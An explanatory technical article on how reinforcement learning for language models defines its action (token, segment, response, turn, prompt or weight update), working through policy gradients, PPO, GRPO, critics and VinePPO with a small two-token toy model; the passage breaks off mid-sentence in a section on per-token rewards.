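# What counts as the action in reinforcement learning for language models: tokens, responses, turns, prompts or weight updates

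## Reinforcement learning and language models: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers developed the method on games, robots and control problems. It has also been a regular stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, since 2022, when OpenAI used it at scale to train InstructGPT to follow written instructions.

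In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment. For a language model, the action could be one token (a word or part of a word), a whole response, a turn in a dialogue, or a prompt for another model. It could even be a change to the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Researchers disagree about which to use, and the choice determines what the theory's other terms refer to.

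### The agent and its environment

A small dice game has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The player starts with a total of zero and at each step either rolls a die, which adds to the total, or holds. Holding ends the game and gives a reward equal to the total. The game also ends if the total goes above 10, in which case the reward is zero.

The player is the *agent*. Everything else, including the die and the scoring rule, is the *environment*. The *state* is the information the agent uses to decide, here the running total, and the *actions* are roll and hold. After each action the environment returns a *reward*: zero for a roll, the total for a hold. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the game, sometimes with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action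 in each state. "Hold at 6 or more, otherwise roll" is a good policy. From a total of 6, holding at once gives a return of 6, while rolling once more and then holding gives 34/6, or about 5.67, on average. Tossing a coin at every step is also a policy, but a worse one.

The game is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a problem defined by states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. How the player reached a total of 6 does not affect what can happen next. Whether this holds depends on what the state contains. If the rules gave a bonus for rolling the same number twice running, the designer would have to add the last roll to the state.

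One complete play is a *rollout*, and its probability is a product of factors from the two sides:

$$p(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here τ is the rollout, ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states, the factor π comes from the policy, and the last factor comes from the environment. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

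If the game is reduced to one decision, it becomes a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward. Here, a dealer gives the player a total, the player either holds or rolls once, and the game gives a reward and ends. The action affects the reward but no later situation, so the player has nothing to plan for, and there is only one action to credit for the reward.

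### Where the agent ends

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The boundary depends on what the agent fully controls, not on what it knows. A dice player may know the odds exactly but cannot choose the roll, so the die is part of the environment. A robot's motors and joints usually are too, although they sit inside the robot's casing. The reward calculation also belongs to the environment, even when the agent has the formula, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set it at will would have no task left.

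The rule allows many choices of action. A driver's actions could be positions of the pedals and steering wheel, muscle twitches, torques at the tyres, or higher-level decisions about where to go. Each description is reasonable for some purpose, and each puts a different amount of machinery into the environment. The boundary is a modelling choice, because it becomes definite only once someone has chosen the states, actions and rewards. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024), a short workshop paper, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift over time, as the agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings.

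The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under the policy, and only states included in the chosen description of the problem have one. If the driver's only action is to pick a destination, "halfway there, in the wrong lane" is not a state, so it has no value in this sense. Theoretical guarantees that depend on values can therefore differ between two equivalent descriptions of the same problem.

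### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prefix, meaning all the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. If z_v is the number for token v, the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$P(v\mid\text{prefix})=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A sampling program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again. It repeats this until it draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The tokens it has produced for the prompt are the *response*.

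Let x be the prompt, y the response, y_t its t-th token and θ the weights. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Software works with the sum of log probabilities because the product of several hundred probabilities becomes too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Gradients add in the same way, so the direction in weight space that makes a response more likely is the sum of the directions that make its tokens more likely.

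The training stages before reinforcement learning also use this sum. Pretraining maximizes it over a large corpus of text, and supervised fine-tuning maximizes it over example responses to prompts (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses itself, and a score determines whether training raises or lowers each response's probability, and how strongly.

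That score commonly comes from a reward model or a program that checks the result. A reward model is a network that developers train on human judgements about which of two responses is better. A checking program might compare a final answer with the known correct answer or run unit tests on generated code. Either way, the score usually arrives once, at the end of the response.

Yang and colleagues describe generation as an MDP in which the next token is the action and the prompt plus the text so far is the state. They point out that, unlike in most reinforcement learning problems, the transition is deterministic, because the new state is just the old text with the token added. All the randomness therefore comes from the policy, whereas in the dice game some also comes from the die. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) instead uses a basic set-up in which the prompt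 is the state, the complete response is the action and there are no state transitions. He also presents the token-by-token view, but notes that many implementations treat the response as a single action.

| Term | Dice game | Text, one token per action | Text, one response per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Running total | Prompt and text so far | Prompt |
| Action | Roll or hold | Next token | Whole response |
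| Transition | Random after a roll | Append the token, with certainty | None; the episode ends |
| Reward | Total at the hold | Usually zero until the last token | One score |
| Type of problem | MDP | MDP | Contextual bandit |

The two right-hand columns can describe the same model, prompts and samples. In the first, the environment appends each token, while in the second, the whole sampling loop is part of the policy. Discounting is rare in both. γ is commonly 1, so a reward at the end counts in full for every token.

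### A toy model

A model small enough to work out by hand is useful for checking claims about training. The one used here has a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and answers a single prompt with exactly two tokens. The first token is a with probability 0.6. The second token is b with probability 0.5 if the first was a, and with probability 0.1 if the first was b. The response "ab" earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

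| Response | Probability | Log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | −0.51 − 0.69 = −1.20 | 0 |
| ab | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | −0.51 − 0.69 = −1.20 | 1 |
| ba | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | −0.92 − 0.11 = −1.02 (rounded) | 0 |
| bb | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | −0.92 − 2.30 = −3.22 | 0 |

The expected reward is 0.30. If tokens are the actions, the text "a" is a state with value 0.50, and the text "b" is a state with value 0 because no continuation of it is rewarded. If responses are the actions, the prompt is the only state, and its value is 0.30. The most probable response, "ba", begins with the less probable first token, so ranking tokens by probability can give a different order from ranking responses.

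### The policy gradient

Training should change θ so as to raise the expected reward. Take the whole response as the action for the moment and write R(x, y) for its reward:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

The obstacle is that R may come from a unit test or a human judge, and neither has a derivative. The way round it uses two facts: R does not depend on θ, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Hence

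$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over responses the model generates, so we can estimate it by sampling. The trainer samples some responses from the model, scores them, and multiplies the log-probability gradient of each by its score. Ronald Williams named this estimator REINFORCE.

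With several actions in a row the argument is the same, except that the rollout τ takes the place of y. The logarithm of the rollout's probability splits into a term for the starting state, terms for the policy and terms for the environment. Only the policy's terms contain θ, and the rest vanish when one takes the gradient:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

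The trainer therefore needs only samples of the environment's behaviour, not a formula for it. Lambert gives the full derivation and several quantities that can replace R(τ). One is the return from step t onward, which works because an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. The trainer reduces this noise by subtracting a number b, called a *baseline*, from the reward. If b does not depend on the action, the expected gradient stays the same, because the extra term is b times the gradient of the sum of all the action probabilities, and that sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

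If training the toy model adjusts only the log-odds of a as the first token, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.4 when the sample starts with a and −0.6 when it starts with b. Without a baseline, a sample of "ab" contributes 0.4 and every other sample contributes zero. The average is 0.12, which is the true gradient, and the variance of a single sample is 0.034. Using the expected reward of 0.30 as the baseline keeps the average at 0.12 and modestly reduces the variance to 0.026. The reduction is much larger if every reward is increased by 10. The true gradient stays the same because all responses gain equally, but the variance without a baseline rises to about 25, while using the new expected reward of 10.30 as the baseline keeps it at 0.026.

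The reward minus this average is an estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. In the toy model, with responses as the actions, "ab" has an advantage of 0.70 and each other response has an advantage of −0.30. In real training, the average isn't known in advance. One way to estimate it is to sample several responses to the same prompt and use the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each one. Lambert explains that including the response's own reward in that mean would make the baseline depend on the action being evaluated, so the estimate would no longer be exactly unbiased.

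### PPO and GRPO

Two descendants of REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, dominate current training pipelines, according to Yang and colleagues.

PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, exists to get several updates out of one batch of samples. REINFORCE has no licence to do this, since after the first update the samples no longer come from the current policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, weight each sampled action by its *importance ratio* ρ, the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and maximize the average of

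$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where A_t is the estimated advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. This *clipping* removes the incentive to push the ratio past the edge of the range. For an action with positive advantage the gradient is zero once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and for one with negative advantage it is zero once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. If the first token of the toy model is the action and a has a positive advantage, the incentive to raise its probability from 0.6 ends at 0.72. A ratio that has moved the wrong way keeps its full gradient, so later updates can correct it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 for clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 for the same objective with no clipping or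 penalty; one task on which training went badly wrong accounts for the negative figure. The usual version for language models has two more parts, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes. A second network, typically about as large as the policy, learns to predict the value at each token and so supplies the baseline. A *KL penalty* subtracts β log(π_θ/π_ref) from the reward at each token, which makes it costly for the trained model's output distribution to move away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning.

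GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, drops the value network. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it partly to save memory and partly because a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to learn accurate values for all the earlier ones. The trainer samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them as r₁ to r_G, and computes for response i

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

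Every token of response i receives this same advantage, and the KL penalty moves from the reward to the loss. Suppose a group of four responses from the toy model contains "ab" once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the tokens of "ab" get an advantage of 1.73 and those of the other responses get −0.58. In 24 per cent of such groups no response is "ab", so the rewards are identical and the group gives no reward signal. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. In *DeepSeekMath* the groups held 64 responses, and training raised a model with 7 billion parameters from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on the harder MATH benchmark. That run made a single update after each round of sampling, so the current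 and sampling policies were the same at each update, every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* has a separate ratio for each token, whereas the one in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the same company ten months later, has one ratio for the entire response.

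## How to find out what a training method treats as its action

Papers on reinforcement learning for language models usually define the action near the start, but the loss function may follow a different convention. It is therefore safer to identify the action by examining the training loop, which can be done with five questions.

1. What does the program draw at random? Only draws from a distribution that training changes count here. The choice of the next training prompt is often random too, but it belongs to the environment.
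2. Whose log-probability does the loss multiply by the reward signal? The signal may be the reward or the advantage. Some programs leave out part of the text the model generated, which practitioners call masking.
3. Over what unit does the program compute the importance ratio? It may compute one ratio per token or one per response. Plain REINFORCE has no ratio at all.
4. To what does the reward attach? It helps to check what the scoring function takes as input, and which pieces of text can end up with different advantages.
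5. After what does something outside the model reply? The reply may come from a user, a search engine, a compiler or an opponent.

### From chess to a maths problem

A program that learns chess by choosing among the legal moves samples one move at a time. The loss multiplies that move's log-probability by the advantage, and the importance ratio compares the move's probability under two versions of the policy. The opponent replies after each move. Each move also gets a reward, which is the game's result for the last move and zero for every earlier one. The answer to all five questions is "the move", so the action is unambiguous.

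Now suppose a programmer rewrites the program to draw a piece first and then a square for it. Each draw is now half a move, but the opponent still replies only to whole moves. The programmer has to decide whether to compute the ratio and the advantage for each half-move or for each whole move. Language-model training has the same structure, and the model often draws hundreds or thousands of tokens between one reply and the next.

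An action cannot be smaller than one random draw, because there is nothing to choose inside a draw. It also cannot extend past a reply from the environment, because the probability of the longer stretch would include factors that belong to the environment. In the original chess program, these two limits coincide. For a model that answers a question in one go, the lower limit is a token and the upper limit is the whole response, and any division in between gives a valid MDP. The log-probability, the ratio and the advantage show which division the programmer used, and the division can differ among the three.

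A standard GRPO loop for single-answer maths is a case where they don't. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a documentation page for its open-source training library TRL, describes such a loop and gives several example reward functions. One of them suits school algebra. It looks for a boxed answer in each response, compares it with the stored answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prompt asks for the solution of 2x + 3 = 7, the trainer samples four responses, two are correct, and one of the correct ones is 200 tokens long.

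For that response, the sampling program makes 200 draws, one per token. The reward function takes the finished text and returns a single reward of 1. The group's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. The trainer copies this number to all 200 tokens. Because every token must have the same advantage, the advantage belongs to the response.

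The loss multiplies each token's log-probability by the copied advantage. The token log-probabilities add up to the response's log-probability, so this is the same as multiplying the response's log-probability by the advantage, apart from a division by the length of 200 tokens. "Token" and "response" are therefore both correct answers to the question about the log-probability. The ratio points more clearly to the token, because the trainer computes one for each of the 200 tokens and, if it makes several updates from one batch, clips each separately. The model receives no outside reply until the response ends.

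This loop samples tokens and computes a ratio for each token, but it rewards responses. Someone might call it token-level because of the sampling and the ratios, or response-level because of the reward and the absence of replies.

A trainer's code may use more than one ratio, so each needs checking. Many trainers generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists the papers whose methods TRL supports, the two programs can give significantly different token probabilities even with the same weights. TRL can correct for this with an additional ratio between the two programs' probabilities, and it has separate settings for the unit of each ratio. A description of the ratio as per token may therefore apply to only one of them.

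### Six possible actions

The choice of action mostly determines the other parts of the problem. The table shows how they are usually defined for each unit. A segment is a stretch of text shorter than the response, such as one step of a mathematical argument.

| Action | Policy | State | Environment | Reward | End of episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The model's next-token distribution | Prompt and text so far | Appends the token; scores the finished text | Usually zero until the last token | End-of-sequence token or length limit |
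| Segment | The model's distribution over the next segment | Prompt and earlier segments | Appends the segment; may score it | One score per segment, or one at the end | Segment that completes the answer |
| Response | The model's distribution over whole responses | Prompt | Supplies the prompt; scores the response | One score | After the single action |
| Turn | The model's distribution over its next turn | History of turns and replies | User, tool or program that replies; scorer | Score for the finished task, sometimes also for each turn | Task finished or turn limit reached |
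| Prompt | The model or search procedure that writes prompts | Task description, sometimes with earlier prompts and their scores | The model that answers the prompt; scorer | Score of the answers | After scoring, or after the last rewrite |
| Weights | The distribution from which a search procedure draws weight changes | None, in the simplest version | The changed model at work on a set of tasks; scorer | Average score over the tasks | After one evaluation |

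One training loop can fit several rows. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes its loop in terms of both turns and tokens. Each assistant output, such as a tool call, is an action, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The environment then samples a reply, which joins the context for the next turn. Only the last token of the last turn receives a reward. Other work fits the segment row. In *Reasoning Language Models* (2025), an action usually appends one reasoning step to the steps so far.

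In the last two rows, the model that answers the questions is part of the environment. It may still sample its tokens at random, but the learner treats that randomness like an opponent's choices in chess and adjusts only the distribution over prompts or over weight changes. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule close to Sutton and Barto's. It places a compiler or a second model acting as a judge in the environment, and a prompt that the agent can rewrite on the agent's side. This fits the prompt row. In the response row, by contrast, the prompt comes from a dataset and the model cannot change it.

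### How definitions vary between authors

Yang and colleagues observe that, without a shared framework, it is hard to tell whether two methods differ in substance or only in framing. For example, papers define the action differently even for the simplest kind of training, in which a model answers a question and a checker scores the finished answer. *RAPID* (2025), which presents a training algorithm for small models, describes this as a one-step MDP, or contextual bandit, with the whole generated text as the action. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as a token-by-token MDP but trains with GRPO, which computes one advantage for each response.

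Researchers disagree about what GRPO treats as its action. Ke and colleagues sort training methods by whether the action is a token, a reasoning step or the full response. They put GRPO with a single final reward under "full response", along with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents over several turns, classifies GRPO as token-level. Both groups mean the same algorithm, and the GRPO loss that Ke and colleagues print has a separate ratio for every token.

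The groups classify methods by different criteria. Ke and colleagues go by the unit that receives its own value and advantage, so they count the PPO training of InstructGPT as token-level, even though its reward also depended on the finished response. Hu and colleagues contrast GRPO with two methods that they class as sequence-level, where a sequence is a whole response or turn. One is RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that uses the mean reward of the other responses as its baseline. The other is GSPO, a variant of GRPO with one importance ratio per response. The unit of the update can explain this contrast, but the advantage cannot, because all three methods compute it by comparing whole responses. The label matters in their paper because they prove different convergence results for the two classes.

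A single work sometimes treats the action in more than one way. Lambert's basic set-up has the response as the action, and he first writes GRPO's objective with one ratio for the whole response. He then presents a version with one ratio per token as an expansion of it, and his comparison of algorithms lists GRPO's ratio as token-level. The two versions are not equivalent, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the token ratios, while the second version averages over tokens. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, is similarly inconsistent. It treats single-response training as a one-step problem with a whole text as the action, and its REINFORCE formula has one action per response. Its PPO formula adds a time index to the action, but the survey still calls that indexed action a sampled response in the explanation below the formula.

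Papers on agents often disagree about whether the model's reasoning is part of the action, even when they describe much the same sequence of text. A typical agent writes some reasoning, then a command, and then waits for a result. In *Stratagem* (2026), which trains models through games, the action is the full response, including both the reasoning and the executable part. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) uses "action" only for the operation that reaches the environment. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) also separates the reasoning from the action, with the policy sampling a reasoning trace first and then an action.

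### When the difference is only wording

Two descriptions differ only in wording if they produce the same change to the weights from the same samples and rewards. GRPO and GSPO meet this test in one common situation. Suppose a response y has advantage A, and the trainer makes one update before it samples again. Every ratio is then 1, as in the *DeepSeekMath* run, so the gradient of a ratio equals the gradient of its logarithm. If ρ_t is the ratio for token t, and GSPO's ratio for the whole response is

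$$\rho_y=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

then at this point

$$\nabla\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\rho_t A\Big]=\frac{A}{|y|}\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{A}{|y|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla[\rho_y A]$$

The left-hand side is the per-token version and the right-hand side is the per-response version. They give the same gradient, so here it doesn't matter which unit the author calls the action. Consistent with this, TRL has a single setting that switches between the per-token and per-response ratios, and Hugging Face notes that the setting has an effect only when training goes slightly off-policy, for example when the trainer makes several updates from one batch.

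The equality can fail after the first such update. Suppose an update to the two-token model raises the probability of a as the first token from 0.6 to 0.75 and lowers the probability of b after it from 0.5 to 0.45. The token ratios for "ab" are then 1.25 and 0.90, and GSPO's ratio is the square root of their product, about 1.06. If the advantage is positive and clipping begins at 1.2, the per-token version stops raising the first token's probability, while the per-response version still raises the probabilities of both tokens.

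Two descriptions of a method can also place the reward differently and still define the same objective. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) puts the whole reward on the end-of-sequence token, gives every other token zero, and notes that this objective is equivalent to the original one for whole responses. The equivalence holds only without discounting, which is the usual setup. Yang and colleagues point out that a discount factor below 1 would shrink the final reward more for longer responses. A value network would also make the token-level and response-level updates differ, because it would give each token its own baseline.

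The same test applies to methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, such as DPO. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) places these methods in the contextual-bandit setting but adds that one can, in theory, recast them as token-level MDPs. Recasting them does not change the training if the loss stays the same.

For agents, the test depends on which tokens the method masks out of the update. In the GRPO baseline that *Resolving Action Bottleneck* describes, every token in a rollout shares one advantage, including the reasoning, so the update is the same whether or not the reasoning is counted as part of the action. *TRCA* (2026), a method for assigning credit to an agent's individual steps, defines the action as the complete output for one step. But it gives the advantage only to the tokens of the executable command and masks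 out the reasoning. The model still samples its reasoning, but the loss never multiplies the reasoning's log-probability by the advantage. In effect, the reasoning becomes part of the state from which the model samples its command, and the same rollouts change the weights differently than they would under the GRPO baseline.

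## Treating each token as an action

One token is the smallest action available, because a token is what the sampling program draws. Let 𝒱 be the vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence token, and T the length of the response. The token-level MDP is then

$$s_t=(x,y_{<t}),\qquad a_t=y_t\in\mathcal V,\qquad s_{t+1}=(s_t,a_t),\qquad r_t=\begin{cases}0 & t<T\\ R(x,y) & t=T\end{cases}$$

with γ = 1. If the trainer puts a KL penalty in the reward, every r_t also contains that token's penalty, so only the score itself is zero before the end.

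Appending a token has a certain result, so the value of choosing a token is simply the value of the text it produces, plus any reward on the way. In the dice game, the value of rolling is an average over six outcomes. For text, a trainer who can estimate V for any prefix needs no separate estimate for actions, and the advantage is

$$A(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The token-level and response-level accounts have the same objective even when there is a KL penalty. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the penalty for a whole response is the expected sum of the penalties for its tokens. The token-level formulation adds a state after every token, and each state has a value.

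### Word-by-word training in 2015

Researchers used this formulation before large language models existed. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small networks to write headlines, translate subtitles and caption images. The action was the next word. "Sequence level" in the title refers to the reward, which came at the end and measured the overlap with a reference text, using the standard scores BLEU and ROUGE-2.

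Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time on headline writing, translation or captioning, because a randomly initialized network with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words almost never produces a sentence of 10 to 30 words worth rewarding. Their method, MIXER, first trains the network to predict the reference texts, a job that pretraining now does. On one dataset this first stage reduced the perplexity, roughly the number of words the network is choosing between, from about 10,000 to 50. MIXER then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and extends it to earlier words in stages. Compared with ordinary next-word training, MIXER raised the headline score from 13.01 to 16.22, the translation score from 17.74 to 20.73 and the caption score from 27.8 to 29.16.

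MIXER also used a simple form of token value. At each word, it predicted the final reward with a linear function of the network's hidden state and used this prediction as the baseline. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a later algorithm for the same kind of task used a second network to predict the value of each token.

### Credit for individual tokens

The toy model shows what token values can do. Its values and advantages are:

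| Text so far | Value | Advantage of a | Advantage of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.30 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| a | 0.50 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the failed response "aa", the first token gets an advantage of +0.2 because it raised the value from 0.30 to 0.50, and the second gets −0.5 because it lost the reward. If the whole response is the action, both tokens get −0.3, so training discourages the good first token along with the bad second one. The token advantages add up to the response's advantage (0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3), as they do for any response, because the intermediate values cancel in the sum.

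Response-level credit is also correct on average. Half the responses that begin with the token a succeed and get +0.7, and the other half fail and get −0.3, which averages to +0.2. For the log-odds of a as the first token, both kinds of advantage give an average gradient of 0.12. The variance of the gradient estimate is 0.026 with the response-level advantage, as calculated earlier, and 0.0024 with the token-level advantage, about eleven times lower. The token-level variance assumes exact values, which are not available for a real model.

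### Estimating values with a critic

The usual estimator is a *critic*, the value network that PPO trains alongside the policy. It typically starts as a copy of the language model with the output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, and it learns by regression on the rewards that followed each prefix. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then converts its predictions into advantages:

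$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{i\ge 0}\lambda^i\,\delta_{t+i}$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage is the change in predicted value from one token to the next. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is R − V(s_t), the final reward minus the predicted value of the current prefix.

Even with an exact critic, the first token of "aa" gets positive credit in a single sample only when λ is low. Its advantage is +0.2 at λ = 0, −0.275 at λ = 0.95 and −0.3 at λ = 1. At the two higher values the critic acts mostly as a baseline, and the token's positive credit appears only in the average over many samples. However, *Le Critique* (2026) explains that an imperfect critic biases the policy gradient when λ is below 1 but only adds noise at λ = 1, and it advises against lowering λ for language models in general.

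If a critic returns 0.30 for every prefix of the toy model, the bias can be severe. At λ = 0, the first token has an advantage of zero whether it is a or b, so training never favours a. At λ = 1, every token gets the response-level advantage, R − 0.30. For values of λ between 0 and 1, the last token still gets R − 0.30, and the advantage shrinks by a factor of λ for each token before it. At λ = 0.95, a token 200 places before the last one gets about 0.004 per cent of R − 0.30.

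Real critics can be close to this. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated the true values of about 5,000 unfinished solutions to some 1,000 maths problems by sampling 20 continuations of each. They compared these estimates with the predictions of PPO's critic and with GRPO's baseline, the group mean. The group mean was off by 0.164 on average. With λ = 1, the critic was off by 0.161 on problems it had not trained on and by 0.152 on problems it had. Most of its predictions were nearly identical to the group mean. Estimating a true value of 0.5 from 20 samples gives an average error of about 0.09, so some of the measured error comes from the reference values, but this affects both methods. The experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a frozen policy, so it doesn't show what a larger critic could learn. Chen and colleagues add that PPO also worked better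 with λ = 1 than with λ = 0.95 in DeepSeek-R1's experiments, as one would expect if the critic was nearly flat.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, had found a similar weakness in a 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance. Yet its explained variance, a standard measure of critic quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks. Both results could occur if the critic learned mainly which problems are easy, since that would account for much of the variation in reward but would not help to choose between continuations of the same solution. Explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a critic provides useful token-level credit.

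Some researchers conclude that the critic needs improving. Several papers from 2026 change its output or its training:

- *Start Classifying* (2026) trains the critic by classification instead of regression on a single number.
- *TPPO* (2026) has the critic output one number per token and adds these up, on the log-odds scale, to get the value of a prefix.
- *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses a critic that writes out its reasoning before it gives a value.
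- *S3AC* (2026) pretrains the critic on 327,680 responses from policies of different strengths. The resulting 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.78 on seven benchmarks, against 79.86 with a critic pretrained on 65,536 responses from the initial policy alone. The gain is small, and the larger dataset could explain it as well as the variety of policies.

Chen and colleagues' Numca method estimates values without a critic. It treats two partial solutions to a problem as the same state if the same numbers have appeared in them, and averages the final rewards of all responses that passed through that state. This reduced the error on maths problems to 0.136. On science questions, where the numbers are a weaker sign of progress, the error was 0.217, against 0.215 for the group mean. Adding Numca to GRPO raised the average score on a set of maths benchmarks from 54.1 to 55.5 per cent.

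Most training pipelines still have no critic, according to a survey by Yang and colleagues, but some researchers argue that critics help on long tasks.

### Fresh samples from a saved prefix

A robot that has dropped a cup cannot return to the moment before. A language model can return to any point in its response, because the state is only text. The trainer feeds the saved prefix back in, and the model continues from exactly the same state. VinePPO uses this to replace the critic. From each chosen prefix it samples K new continuations, scores them and takes the mean as the value:

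$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \eta_k\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)$$

The continuations η_k are used only to estimate values, not in the policy update. The estimate is unbiased for any K, and the advantage can safely use the change in value from one state to the next, which is risky with a poor critic. The first token of "aa" then gets its +0.2 on average, with some noise. With K = 9, the default in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, the estimate of V(a) has a standard deviation of 0.17. The estimate of V(b) is always zero because no continuation of "b" succeeds.

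Sampling from every prefix would take a lot of compute, so VinePPO estimates values only at the boundaries between reasoning steps and gives all the tokens in a step the same advantage. A ten-step solution still needs about 90 extra continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and MATH with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, keeping PPO's other settings unchanged. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO in every comparison. Its iterations took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger one, but it needed fewer of them, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. PPO also needed 112 GB of extra memory for its separate value network when training the 7-billion-parameter model.

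This is good evidence that more accurate credit assignment within a response improves training, because the PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in their value estimates. It is weaker evidence that fresh sampling is practical today. Chen and colleagues object that the computation it requires grows rapidly with response length. The responses used to pretrain *S3AC*'s critic averaged about 21,600 tokens, far longer than a typical solution to a school maths problem.

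### Rewards for individual tokens

If one score at the end makes credit hard to assign, another option is to supply more scores. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) argues for this with a theorem and an algorithm called Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO).

The theorem concerns a learner searching for the best response of H tokens from a vocabulary of A tokens, where a response's score is the log-probability that a strong model gives it. If the learner sees only the total score, it may have to try all A^H responses. If it sees a score for each token, then once the opening tokens make a response too improbable to be the best, it can rule out every response with the same opening. With these per-token scores, it needs at most A^min(ξ+1, H) tries if some response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ). For a vocabulary of two tokens, responses of three tokens and ξ = 1, that is at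 most four tries instead of eight.

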